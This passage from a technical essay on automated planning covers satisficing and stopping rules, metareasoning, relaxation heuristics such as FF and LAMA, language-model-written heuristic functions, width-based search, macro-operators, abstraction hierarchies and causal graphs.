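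The performance of planners matched this division. FF, a general planner that works toward states with a low estimated distance to the goal, did very well in domains where it is easy to find a plan but hard to find the shortest one. In domains where finding any plan is NP-hard, planners of this type ran into dead ends they did not detect. Graphplan, which looks only for plans with the fewest possible time steps, was solving hard subproblems that FF did not have to solve. Helmert therefore thought it unfair to judge the two types by the size of problem they could handle.

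Researchers chose these domains for competitions, so they may not be typical of the problems agents meet. The later competitions still gave similar results. In five of their domains, including one about planning satellite observations, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time by achieving one goal after another. The Airport domain is the most striking exception because some of its test problems use realistic data from Munich Airport. But Helmert's proof that the domain is PSPACE-complete uses taxiways laid out to imitate a sliding-token puzzle, and real airports are unlikely to have such a layout.

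### When to stop looking

Satisficing does not specify how good an option must be to accept it, but one simple case has an exact answer. Suppose an agent can examine as many options as it likes, each with a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent wants the highest possible value after subtracting 0.02 for each option it examines.

Let *z* be the value of the best option so far. Another look improves on it with probability 1 − *z*, and the average improvement is then (1 − *z*)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − *z*)²/2. The agent should continue as long as this is more than the cost and stop when the two are equal:

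(1 − *z*)²/2 = 0.02

This gives *z* = 0.8. One option in five meets that standard, so the agent needs five looks on average and spends 0.10. The options it accepts lie between 0.8 and 1 and are worth 0.9 on average, which leaves a net value of 0.8. Other standards do worse:

| Standard | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (take the first) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
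| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

An agent that accepted only a perfect option would never stop searching. If each look takes less effort, the agent should raise its standard, but slowly. At a quarter of the effort per look, the best standard is 0.9 and the agent looks ten times.

The net value equals the standard because the best standard is what the agent can expect to get by continuing to search. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon showed this for a house seller, whose acceptance price on any day should equal what the seller can expect to get by waiting. With a deadline, this price falls as time runs out. Suppose the agent above gets at most three looks and can't return to an option it has refused. It should take the first option only if it is worth more than about 0.60, the second only if it is worth more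 than 0.48, and the third whatever it is worth.

In these cases satisficing is optimal, but only because the agent knows the cost of searching and how values are distributed. Simon pointed out that a seller would need nearly complete information about the chances of future offers to calculate the right prices. A real seller would start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Simon did not define satisficing as the best trade-off between quality and effort, because his central argument was that organisms generally do not know these costs.

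Planning also differs from this example because successive plans are not independent draws. A planner can improve its last plan or use it to identify the difficult parts of the problem, so the likely benefit of further search changes as the search goes on.

### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended this reasoning to individual steps of thought. They treated a computation as an action that takes time and affects the world only by changing what the agent does next. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus the loss caused by the delay.

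Suppose a driver can take a main road that needs 30 minutes or a back road that needs 20 if a bridge is open and 40 if it is closed. The bridge is open with probability 1/4, so the back road takes 35 minutes on average, and a driver who doesn't check will take the main road. Checking the bridge takes one minute. It saves ten minutes a quarter of the time, or 2.5 minutes on average, for a net gain of 1.5 minutes. If checking took three minutes, the driver should take the main road without checking. And if the back road took 32 minutes with the bridge open, even a one-second check would be wasted, because the driver would take the main road whatever the result.

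A planner should therefore think about actions whose estimated values are close and uncertain, and ignore any action that further thought could not make the favorite. But the value of one computation is hard to estimate because it depends on which others may follow it. Russell and Wefald usually simplified the problem by assuming that the agent would act right after the computation under consideration. An agent that makes this assumption may stop too early, since two checks can be useful together when neither is useful alone.

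### The best program for a limited machine

In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian asked instead which program a designer should install in a machine of limited speed and memory. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it will face. Such a program doesn't have to choose the best action every time, or decide optimally how long to compute before acting.

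In their main example, a machine sorts letters by reading the postcodes while more letters keep arriving. A large recognition program makes fewer mistakes than a small one but takes longer. The better choice depends on how fast the letters arrive and how serious a mistake is. By this definition, an agent with limited computing power always has a rational way to behave, which may involve planning, stored rules or both.

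Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths use a similar idea, resource rationality, to explain human thinking. They assume that people use strategies that best balance the quality of a decision against the time and effort of reaching it, given what a brain can do. They apply this idea to anchoring, in which people who estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial number tend to end up too close to that number. In their account, each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so the best strategy stops before the error is gone.

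The weak point of such explanations is the assumed penalty for thinking longer, which researchers can seldom measure directly. If they can choose the penalty after seeing the behavior, they can make nearly any behavior look like a sensible compromise. They need to estimate it from one task and use it to predict behavior in another.

Both theories also leave open how an agent comes to have the right program. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues objected that the adaptive toolbox leaves the intractable problem to evolution, and the same objection applies here. Selection or training may find a good program, but nothing in the definition ensures that it will find the best one.

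### Deciding how to think is hard too

An agent that manages its own thinking has to solve a further problem, called metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) shows that this problem can itself be intractable.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's first example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best schedule is three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the company should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole schedule because the savings in the third city come late. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best schedule is NP-complete in general.

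A second problem is deciding which options to investigate. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, but has time for only some of the tests that would show what is there. Even choosing the first test is NP-hard. A third, harder problem is choosing a sequence of tests in which each test depends on the results so far. A robot might face a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and it will destroy itself if it guesses wrong. Finding the sequence that gives it the best chance of identifying the gap is PSPACE-hard, like planning itself.

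Conitzer and Sandholm held that a limited agent may still gain from deciding how to think, even if that decision is as hard as planning. They concluded only that the ideal policies of decision theory are not always feasible, and suggested looking for approximations and for special cases that can be solved quickly.

The newspaper problem is NP-complete, but it can be solved quickly in practice. It is easy if each additional hour spent on a city saves less than the one before, since the company can then always give the next hour to the city where it saves most. Real algorithms often break this condition, for instance by needing setup time before they produce any improvement. Even then, the company can divide the night into minutes, work through the cities one at a time, and record the largest total saving so far for each possible number of minutes. For three cities and 300 minutes, this takes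 fewer than 150,000 additions. The method becomes slow only when the number of time steps is astronomically large, far more than any agent has for planning.

That shortcut doesn't work for the robot at the gap, but the robot may lose little by choosing its tests imperfectly. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, identifying a staircase is worth 2, identifying a hole is worth 1, and the robot has time for two tests. The best policy has an expected value of 5/12. It starts with dropping an object and listening for it to land, even though that test can never identify the gap on its own. A robot that looks only one test ahead starts by checking whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap on its own. Its expected value is 1/3, or 80% of the best. This is one small example, and looking one test ahead can do much worse in others.

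Deciding how to decide also takes time, which threatens an infinite regress. An agent can avoid the regress by following a fixed top-level rule that requires no thought. Russell and Subramanian described one for an agent that doesn't know when it will have to act, and whose planner does better with more time. The agent runs the planner for one second, then again from the start for two seconds, then for four, and so on, always keeping the best plan so far. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run has had more than a quarter of the total time. So on a computer four times as fast, the agent does at least as well as one that knew the deadline in advance and spent all its time on a single run.

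## Heuristics that a planner derives from the problem itself

People had to supply GPS with guidance. Since the late 1990s, planners have calculated this kind of guidance from the problem description alone, even for domains their programmers had never heard of. This weakens the case for collections of domain heuristics, because one general program can produce a new heuristic for each new problem.

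### How A* uses an estimate

A* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state *s*, it records *g*(*s*), the number of actions taken to get there, and *h*(*s*), the heuristic function's estimate of how many are still needed. Their sum, *f*(*s*), estimates the length of a whole plan that passes through *s*. A* repeatedly picks the state with the lowest *f*, finds the states that each possible action leads to, and adds the new ones to the list. It stops when the state it picks meets the goal.

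If *h* never overestimates, it is called admissible, and A* finds the shortest possible plan, because any shorter plan would pass through a state on the list with a lower *f*, and A* would have picked that state first. If *h* is zero everywhere, A* explores states in order of their distance from the start, like breadth-first search. If *h* is always exactly right, A* can explore only the states on a shortest plan.

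If ten actions are possible at every step and the shortest plan has 20 actions, a blind search faces 10^20 sequences, which would take about three million years to check at a million per second. One measure of a heuristic function is its effective branching factor, the number of choices per step at which a blind search would be as large as the search guided by the heuristic. With an effective branching factor of 1.5, the guided search covers about 1.5^20, or 3,300, sequences and takes a few milliseconds. The search still grows exponentially with plan length, and at the same branching factor a plan of 100 actions requires about 4 × 10^17 sequences.

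A planner that doesn't need the shortest plan can use greedy best-first search, which ranks states by *h* alone. This is often much faster, but the plan may be longer than necessary.

### Ignoring what actions delete

A planner can build a heuristic function by relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. In a maze with the walls removed, for example, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is an estimate of the distance still to go. Every route through the real maze is also possible without walls, so the estimate is never too high.

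A person chose which constraint to drop from the maze, but a program can relax a STRIPS problem mechanically by erasing the list of facts that each operator deletes. Facts that become true then stay true, so after driving from A to B, the truck is in both places. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2006) describes this as each variable being able to hold several values at once.

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, uses a small delivery problem to illustrate this. The truck and package 1 are at A, and package 2 is at B. Package 1 has to go to B, and package 2 has to go to A. The shortest real plan has six actions:

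1. Load package 1 at A.
2. Drive to B.
3. Unload package 1.
4. Load package 2.
5. Drive to A.
6. Unload package 2.

The relaxed plan leaves out the fifth action, driving back to A. Driving to B did not delete "truck at A", so the truck can still unload package 2 there. The relaxed plan therefore has five actions instead of six.

This is accurate enough to guide the search. At the start, the truck can either load package 1 or drive to B empty. Loading lowers the estimate from 5 to 4, while driving empty leaves it at 5, so the planner loads first. Over the real plan, the estimate goes 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It stays the same once, on the drive to B, and never rises.

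### Fast estimates of the relaxed cost

As Bylander showed, a planner can find some plan in polynomial time when actions delete nothing, but finding the shortest one is still NP-hard. A planner may need an estimate for millions of states, so it approximates the length of the shortest plan.

One approximation is the number of rounds of relaxed actions needed to reach the hardest goal alone. In the delivery problem, getting package 1 to B takes two rounds, because loading and driving can happen in the same round. Getting package 2 to A takes three, so the estimate is 3. This estimate is admissible, but it would still be 3 if a hundred more packages were waiting at B. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning* points out that ignoring the easier goals often gives poor estimates when actions happen one at a time.

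Another approximation adds up the number of actions needed for each goal, as if the goals were independent. Each package then needs 3 actions, for a total of 6. This matches the length of the shortest plan only by luck, because the sum includes the drive to B twice and leaves out the drive back. For ten packages going from B to A, the sum would be 30, but the shortest plan has 22 actions.

The planner FF, short for Fast-Forward, constructs an actual relaxed plan and counts its actions. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) describes the two phases. The first works forward from the current state in layers:

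- The first layer of actions loads package 1 and drives to B.
- The second unloads package 1 at B and loads package 2.
- The third unloads package 2 at A, and both goals are now true.

The second phase works backward from the goals, picking an action that achieves each one, then actions that achieve the preconditions of those actions, and so on. Both packages need the truck at B, but FF picks that drive only once, so it counts five actions. The whole calculation takes polynomial time, because every layer before the last adds at least one new fact. The relaxed plan FF finds may not be the shortest, so its estimate can be too high.

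If the layers stop growing before all the goals are true, no relaxed plan exists. No real plan exists either, so the planner can discard the state. This solves the earlier problem with location 7, which has roads in but none out. Ignoring deletions does not create new roads, so if the truck goes to location 7 while other packages are undelivered, FF's estimate becomes infinite and the planner tries something else.

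### FF and LAMA in competition

FF also uses the relaxed plan to choose its next action, giving preference to actions that achieve one of the plan's first subgoals. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2003) calls these helpful actions. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) reported that FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 International Planning Competition. By 2004, 12 of the 13 competitors that did not guarantee shortest plans used estimates based on relaxed plans.

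Old competition results are hard to compare because the computers and problems changed. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reran 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 on the same modern machines. It used problems from 42 domains, scaled to be challenging, and gave each planner 30 minutes per problem. The table lists the planners that set a new record when they appeared.

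| Planner | Competition | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBox | 1998 | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, updated | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

BlackBox translated planning problems into logical formulas. Two years later, FF solved almost 13 times as many problems as BlackBox, and no planner beat it until LAMA. LAMA combines FF's estimate of the remaining work with a second estimate, the number of landmarks still to be reached. Landmarks are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as "package 5 in truck". Levitron, the latest record holder, is a portfolio planner, which divides its time among several methods. One of them is width-based search, which favors states containing new combinations of facts.

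The 2023 competition was a good test of generality because all seven domains in its classical track were new. They included Rubik's Cube and the layout of quantum circuits. The organizers ran the 2011 version of LAMA as a baseline. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that no competitor scored higher than LAMA in the speed track, and only three did in the plan-quality track. But LAMA did badly in some domains. In Labyrinth, where the maze changes between the agent's moves, it scored 1.0 for plan quality, while the best competitor scored 14.1.

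Lequen and colleagues also found old planners that still beat newer ones in particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. The researchers excluded SGPlan, a family of successful planners, because the source code of its 2008 entry showed that it relied on knowledge of specific domains.

### Why the relaxation often works

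Hoffmann examined 30 domains, including all those from the first four competitions, to find out why ignoring deletions works so well. He treated each problem as a landscape in which a state's height is its estimated distance from the goal, measured as the length of the shortest plan that ignores deletions. A planner that always moves downhill can enter a dead end that has a finite estimate, get stuck in a valley where every way out leads uphill first, or wander across a flat area where the estimate gives no guidance.

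FF's search method, enforced hill-climbing, can cope with small valleys and flat areas. It runs a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a lower estimate, moves there for good, and starts again. In the small delivery problem, it must look two actions ahead to get past the stall on the drive to B. The breadth-first search takes a lot of computation only when the nearest better state is many steps away.

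Hoffmann proved that the relaxation detects every dead end in 24 of the 30 domains. In 17 of those 24, the way out of a valley never exceeds a fixed number of steps, however large the problem, and 13 of the 17 have no valleys at all. In 12 of the 17, the way out of a flat area is also limited to a fixed number of steps, so FF's search would take polynomial time if it had the exact relaxed costs. Logistics and Gripper are among these 12.

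FF only estimates these costs, but Hoffmann proved that its estimates detect the same dead ends as the exact costs. He also found in experiments that the search landscape usually keeps its shape with these estimates, and FF performed very well in 11 of the 12 domains. In the other domain, the proven bound was constant but, at 31 steps, too large to help.

The relaxation fails where deletions matter most. In the Mystery domain, trucks use up limited fuel, but in the relaxed problem they never run out, so FF may find a relaxed plan when no real plan exists. In the Munich Airport problems, two planes that block each other's way can pass straight through each other in the relaxed plan. *SAP Speaks PDDL* uses FF's estimate to plan the handling of business documents, where a relaxed plan can archive a customer quote before processing it.

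The blocks world gives a small example of a valley. A robot arm holds block C, and block B is on block A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm should put C down first, but in the relaxed problem it can put C on B right away and then move B, because B still counts as having nothing on top. Putting C down raises the exact relaxed cost from 3 to 4, so the estimate favors the wrong move. With tall stacks, the path out of such a valley can be arbitrarily long.

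If the description leaves out the arm and lets blocks move directly from place to place, the valleys disappear and FF becomes much more efficient. A general planner's performance therefore depends partly on how a person writes the description. Hoffmann tried to detect automatically which domains have easy landscapes, but he reported that the attempt was not very successful.

### Almost perfect estimates

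In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) calculated how far the exact relaxed cost can fall below the real cost in large problems. It is at least about three-quarters of the real cost in Logistics, two-thirds in Gripper, and a quarter in the blocks world. By contrast, an estimate based only on the most expensive goal, or on any fixed number of goals, can become an arbitrarily small fraction of the real cost in all seven domains they studied.

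Even a nearly perfect estimate doesn't always make A* fast. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) gave A* a hypothetical estimate that was too low by a small constant, such as a single action, everywhere except near the goal. They proved that in Gripper, the blocks world and an elevator domain, the number of states A* must explore still grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

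The robot in Gripper has two arms, and with 16 balls the shortest plan has 47 actions. If the estimate is one too low, every state along a shortest plan has an *f* of 46 until just before the end, and A* must explore all of these states to rule out a plan of 46 actions. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so the shortest plans pass through about half of all the states in the problem. In the workshop version of the paper, Helmert and Röger (2007) counted 5,046,269 states that A* had to explore, which is an effective branching factor of about 1.4 over 47 steps. If the estimate is three too low, A* has to explore nearly all ten million states and does no better than breadth-first search.

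Ira Pohl had proved a more encouraging result in 1977, that A* explores a number of states proportional to the plan's length if its heuristic's error stays below a constant. However, he assumed a single goal state and only one route to each state. Helmert and Röger note that the usual planning domains violate the second assumption, because independent tasks can be done in many orders. An almost perfect estimate is also infeasible to compute in many domains. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can produce one for any domain from the first four competitions in which finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

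These results are mainly about proving that no shorter plan exists. The leading planners that guaranteed shortest plans solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, while FF, which gives no such guarantee, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Even finding a shortest plan becomes easy if the planner detects that the balls are interchangeable, because it then only has to track how many are in each room. A program can look for interchangeable objects in any problem, so this technique is also general, but it shrinks the set of states instead of improving the estimate.

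### Heuristic functions written by language models

Relaxation uses the same procedure in every domain. A language model can instead write a heuristic function in code from a description of the domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave several models the rules of a domain, two example problems, and sample heuristic functions for Gripper and Logistics. They requested 25 Python functions for each domain, tested them all on 99 training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. A greedy best-first search then used that function on 90 new problems.

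The search checks that every action is possible, so a bad heuristic function can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan. Asking a model for the plan directly does not provide this guarantee. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested that approach separately in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*.

DeepSeek R1 produced the best functions. The table compares them with FF's estimate, both in the same slow Python planner and in a much faster C++ planner.

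| Domain (90 problems each) | FF's estimate, Python | FF's estimate, C++ | Model-written, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 24 | 27 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 34 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 36 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 41 | 59 |
| Total | 243 | 295 | 373 |

The model-written functions also solved slightly more problems than the leading method for learning a heuristic function statistically from solved problems, which solved 371. The experiments cost about $7 in total. The test problems had up to 488 blocks, compared with up to 29 in the training problems, so the functions had not just been fitted to problems of one size.

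The gains over the C++ planner come entirely from three domains. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. Ignoring deletions lets the agent use the same spanner for every nut, so FF's estimate doesn't reflect the loss when the agent walks past one it needs. DeepSeek R1's function accounts for the single-use limit by assigning a different spanner to each nut and adding a large penalty if there aren't enough.

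Results varied considerably between models. Of the functions that a small version of DeepSeek R1 wrote, 64.5% crashed on every training problem, and its best ones solved only 214 problems in total. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But several of these domains are decades old, and the models had probably read about them during training, so the results are weaker evidence about entirely new domains.

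*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar method to problems with numerical variables, using functions written in Rust. The method matched the best existing planners for such problems in many cases.

### Environment and goal

Efficient search needs specialized heuristics, but Wentworth argued that a general planner does not need a new set for every task. Relaxation gives it a general procedure for generating them, and the useful ones depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because an environment imposes the same few constraints on nearly everything one does in it. For example, someone who is short of time can start planning almost anything, whether a meeting, a workout or a shopping trip, by looking for a free slot in the calendar. Separately, Wentworth expected training to favor general procedures for generating heuristics.

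Planning research supports much of this. From a given state, FF builds the same layers whatever the goal is. The goal only determines how many layers FF needs and which facts it works backward from. Hoffmann's bounds hold for every solvable problem in a domain, and so for every goal the domain allows. In each of eight domains, Corrêa and colleagues used a single function for 90 problems with different starting states and goals, and the same procedure produced all eight functions.

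But the quality of a heuristic can depend heavily on the goal, even when the environment and starting state are the same. Suppose a single block sits beside a stack of eleven. Putting every block on the table takes the robot arm 20 actions, and the exact relaxed cost is also 20. Rebuilding the top ten blocks in the same order on the single block takes 38 actions, but the relaxed cost is only 11, because blocks that have been taken apart still count as stacked, as Helmert and Mattmüller showed.

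The procedure also needs an accurate world model that it can relax. FF and LAMA receive a complete list of actions and their effects, which a driver in real traffic does not have.

Planners compensate for the uneven quality of heuristic estimates by using several at once. LAMA runs multiple searches with different heuristic functions, and developers described 25 of the 65 entries in the 2023 classical track as portfolios. This resembles the collection of special techniques that Bylander predicted, except that each technique in these planners works in many domains, including some created after the technique itself.

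## Breaking large problems into small ones

A good heuristic function shortens a search, but the planner still searches one large space. The planner can instead divide the problem into pieces small enough to search completely, as the dispatcher does by handling one package at a time. A general planner has to find such a division from the facts and operators alone, unless the person who wrote the problem description already included one.

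### Width

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced a search that uses no estimate of the distance to the goal. Iterated Width (IW) is a breadth-first search with an extra test, which depends on a small number *k*:

1. The search generates states in order of their distance from the start.
2. It keeps a new state only if some combination of at most *k* facts is true there that was not true in any earlier state.
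3. It discards all other states, as if they were duplicates.
4. If it runs out of states before reaching the goal, it starts again with *k* one higher.

Suppose the truck starts at location 1, and package 5 has to go from location 3 to location 7. With *k* = 1, the search keeps a state only if it makes a single fact true for the first time. The search tries driving to every location first, so "truck at 7" soon stops being new. It keeps the state reached by loading package 5 at location 3, because "package 5 in truck" is new. But driving from there to location 7 adds no new fact, so the search discards the resulting state and never delivers the package. With *k* = 2, the search keeps that state because "truck at 7" and "package 5 in truck" have never been true together, and one more action delivers the package.

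Each state the search keeps uses up at least one new combination, so it cannot keep more states than there are combinations. The delivery problem has 120 single facts and 7,140 pairs, so with *k* = 2 the search keeps at most 7,260 of the 2.6 × 10^11 states. With ten more packages, the limit would still be only 26,565. With *n* facts, the limit grows roughly as *n*^*k*. For 120 facts, it is about 288,000 at *k* = 3 and 8.5 million at *k* = 4, so the method is only practical when *k* is small.

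The width of a problem is the smallest *k* that allows a chain of sets of facts from the start to the goal, with at most *k* facts in each set. Adding one suitable action to any shortest plan for one set must give a shortest plan for the next. In the example, the sets are "truck at 3", "package 5 in truck", "package 5 in truck and truck at 7", and "package 5 at 7", so the width is 2. Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that IW finds a shortest plan when *k* equals the width, though it may find a longer plan at a smaller *k* and stop there.

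The condition has to hold for every shortest plan. *Computing Planning Width*, by Song, Umboh and colleagues, shows this with a blocks-world example in which block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. "Holding C" cannot be the last stone before the goal, because one of the shortest ways to pick up C leaves B on top of A. The stone has to combine two facts, "holding C" and "nothing on A".

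Song and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a problem's width is at most *k* is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. IW can still exploit low width without computing it first, because it tries *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the failed attempts at small *k* take little time.

To measure how common low widths are, Lipovetzky and Geffner split competition problems from 37 domains into 37,921 problems with one goal each. On average across the domains, IW needed *k* = 1 for 37% of these problems and *k* = 2 for 51%. Less than 12% had a higher width. With two hours and two gigabytes of memory per problem, IW solved 34,627 of them, ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762, and a search with a heuristic function solved 34,849. IW solved nearly as many as the heuristic search even though it uses the goal only to recognize when to stop.

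### Many goals at once

Most competition problems have several goals, and the task of achieving them all at once usually has a large width. If IW had to track ten packages together, it might need to consider combinations of ten facts, and 120 facts form more than 10^14 such combinations.

Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner SIW (Serialized Iterated Width) therefore achieves the goals one after another. It runs IW until one goal is true, commits to the state it has reached, and runs IW again from there until another goal is true along with those already achieved. SIW takes whichever goal it reaches first, so nobody has to supply an order. For ten packages, it runs ten searches that each keep at most 7,260 states if no goal needs more than *k* = 2.

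Committing to a state is risky because achieving one goal can make another impossible. SIW reduces this risk by checking, in a relaxed problem, whether the remaining goals still seem reachable without undoing the finished ones. If no road leads out of location 7, this check stops SIW from delivering there too early. But fuel never runs out in the relaxed problem, so the check does not detect when a truck has used too much fuel on its first delivery.

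The table compares how easy the goals were separately with how many complete problems SIW solved.

| Domain | Single goals of width 1 or 2 | Complete problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Logistics | 100% | 28 of 28 |
| Peg solitaire | 100% | 6 of 30 |
| Trucks (deliveries with deadlines) | 100% | 2 of 30 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| NoMystery (deliveries with limited fuel) | 100% | 0 of 20 |

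In the last four domains, a mistake often cannot be undone. A peg that leaves the board never returns, and a robot cannot cross a tile it has painted. Each goal is easy to achieve alone, so the difficulty comes from combining them.

Even so, SIW solved 819 of 1,150 competition problems, slightly more than the 789 solved by a simple planner with a heuristic function. Lipovetzky and Geffner also built a planner that prefers new combinations of facts but can still return to earlier states, and that uses landmarks, helpful actions and a heuristic function. It solved 1,070 problems, including 19 of the 20 in NoMystery, compared with 1,065 for LAMA and 909 for FF. A version without one of its time-saving techniques solved 1,020. Removing the preference for new combinations from that version reduced the total to 902, while removing the heuristic function instead reduced it only to 965.

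### Macro-operators

Sometimes a planner cannot achieve all its goals in any order without temporarily undoing some of them. In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. Once the first few tiles are in place, the player may have to move them again to bring in the next one. In 1985, Richard Korf published a solution that used macro-operators, fixed sequences of actions that a planner treats as a single action. Each macro puts one more tile in place and returns the earlier tiles to their positions by the end.

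Korf's program needs eight macros to bring the empty square to its place, one for each wrong position. It needs seven for the first tile, six for the second, and so on down to two for the sixth. The last two tiles are then already in place. These 35 macros solve all 181,440 solvable arrangements without further search. For Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, fewer than 250 are enough.

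The program has to search for the macros only once. The result is a set of domain heuristics produced by a general method. The method relies on a special property of these puzzles: a macro's effect on the next piece depends only on that piece's position, not on the other pieces still out of place. The table of macros works from any starting position, but only for one goal arrangement.

Adding macros to an ordinary search can make it slower. With ten actions to choose from at each step, finding an eight-step plan can require searching up to 100 million sequences. Adding ten macros raises the number of choices to 20 per step. If the macros shorten the plan to four steps, the search shrinks to 160,000 sequences, but if they shorten it only to seven, the search grows to about 1.3 billion. A planner that learns macros from experience therefore needs a way to select which ones to keep. Steven Minton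 called this the utility problem.

### Levels of abstraction

A traveler going from a village in Spain to one in Poland can choose the countries first, then the highways, then the local roads. In 1987 Korf showed that, under ideal conditions, planning at several levels like this can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan.

Suppose a plan has 64 steps, with ten choices at each step. A blind search has 10^64 possible sequences to consider. If the planner instead finds an outline of four steps, expands each of them into four smaller steps, and then expands each of those 16 into four actions, it solves 21 small problems with 10^4 possible sequences each, or 210,000 in total. A plan four times as long needs one more level, which raises the total to 850,000.

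These savings depend on strict conditions, which Craig Knoblock set out in 1991. The pieces must stay about the same size as problems grow, so longer plans need more levels. The planner must also be able to fill in every step of an outline without going back to change the outline. If each step has an independent 10% chance of being impossible to fill in, about one outline in five works at 16 steps, but only about one in 850 at 64 steps.

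Knoblock's program ALPINE produced the levels of abstraction automatically. It analyzed the operators and ordered the facts so that filling in details would not disturb what the planner had decided at a higher level. But this ordering does not ensure that the details can be filled in. In 1995 Bäckström and Jonsson showed that ALPINE's hierarchies can slow planning exponentially and produce plans exponentially longer than necessary. They also found that it is computationally hard to construct hierarchies that reliably lead to good plans.

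In practice, people often supply the levels. A hierarchical task network, or HTN, contains methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. For example, a method for delivering a package might be to fetch it, drive to its destination and unload it. The method for fetching it might be to drive to it and load it. These two methods reproduce the dispatcher's rule. Someone who knows about location 7 can add a method that leaves deliveries there until last. When a task has several methods, the planner searches for a combination that works.

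HTN planners can handle very large problems because people have already removed most of the bad choices, not because the language makes planning easy. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that HTN planning is undecidable in general, because tasks can contain further copies of themselves and the planner can interleave their steps. Less human help is sometimes enough. With a policy sketch, a short set of rules about which subgoal to pursue next, width search can solve many domains where SIW fails.

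### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows which variables in a problem depend on which others. It has an arrow from variable *u* to variable *v* if some action that changes *v* also requires or changes *u*. In the delivery problem, one variable can give the truck's position and ten others the positions of the packages. Loading a package requires the truck to be at the package's location, so an arrow goes from the truck to each package. No arrows go from the packages to the truck, because the packages never restrict where the truck can drive.

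A program can construct this graph from the operators and find that it has no cycles. It can then plan what should happen to the packages first and add the truck's movements afterward. If the truck had room for only three packages, loading a package would change both the package's position and the truck's free space. These two variables would then have arrows to each other, and this separation would no longer work.

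Jonsson and colleagues proved that planning is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case when the graph has no cycles. Researchers had expected these problems to be easier because they had used graphs without cycles to construct levels of abstraction, calculate heuristic functions and identify easy classes of problems. The proof uses nested loops. Variables near the top of the graph switch the inner loops on and off, and variables at the bottom can advance only after an inner loop has finished. All the arrows point downward, so the graph has no cycles.

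They also found two extra conditions that help. One is that every variable can get from any of its values to any other. A fast algorithm can then decide whether a plan exists, although deciding whether one of a given length exists remains PSPACE-complete. The delivery problem meets this condition if roads connect all the locations in both directions, but not if location 7 has no exit. The other condition applies when every variable is true or false, and requires that each variable either can change in only one direction or can always reverse a change while the other variables stay the same. Deciding whether a plan exists is then NP-complete.

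Bäckström and Nebel (1995), in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*, looked for easy cases that might be useful for controlling industrial processes. They found that a planner can always produce a plan in polynomial time if each action changes only one variable and all actions that require a variable without changing it require the same value. Without either restriction, even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. The delivery problem breaks the second restriction, because loading at location 3 and loading at location 5 require the truck to be in different places, so this theorem does not explain why the dispatcher's problem is easy.

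### Short plans

In *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning*, Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2013) observed that the known easy cases of planning often don't match the cases of practical interest. They asked whether planning becomes easy when the plan is short. They used parameterized complexity, which measures running time in terms of the problem's size *n* and a parameter *k*, here the maximum plan length. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*, where *f* can grow very fast but *c* does not depend on *k*. A running time of 2^*k* × *n* qualifies, but *n*^*k* does not.

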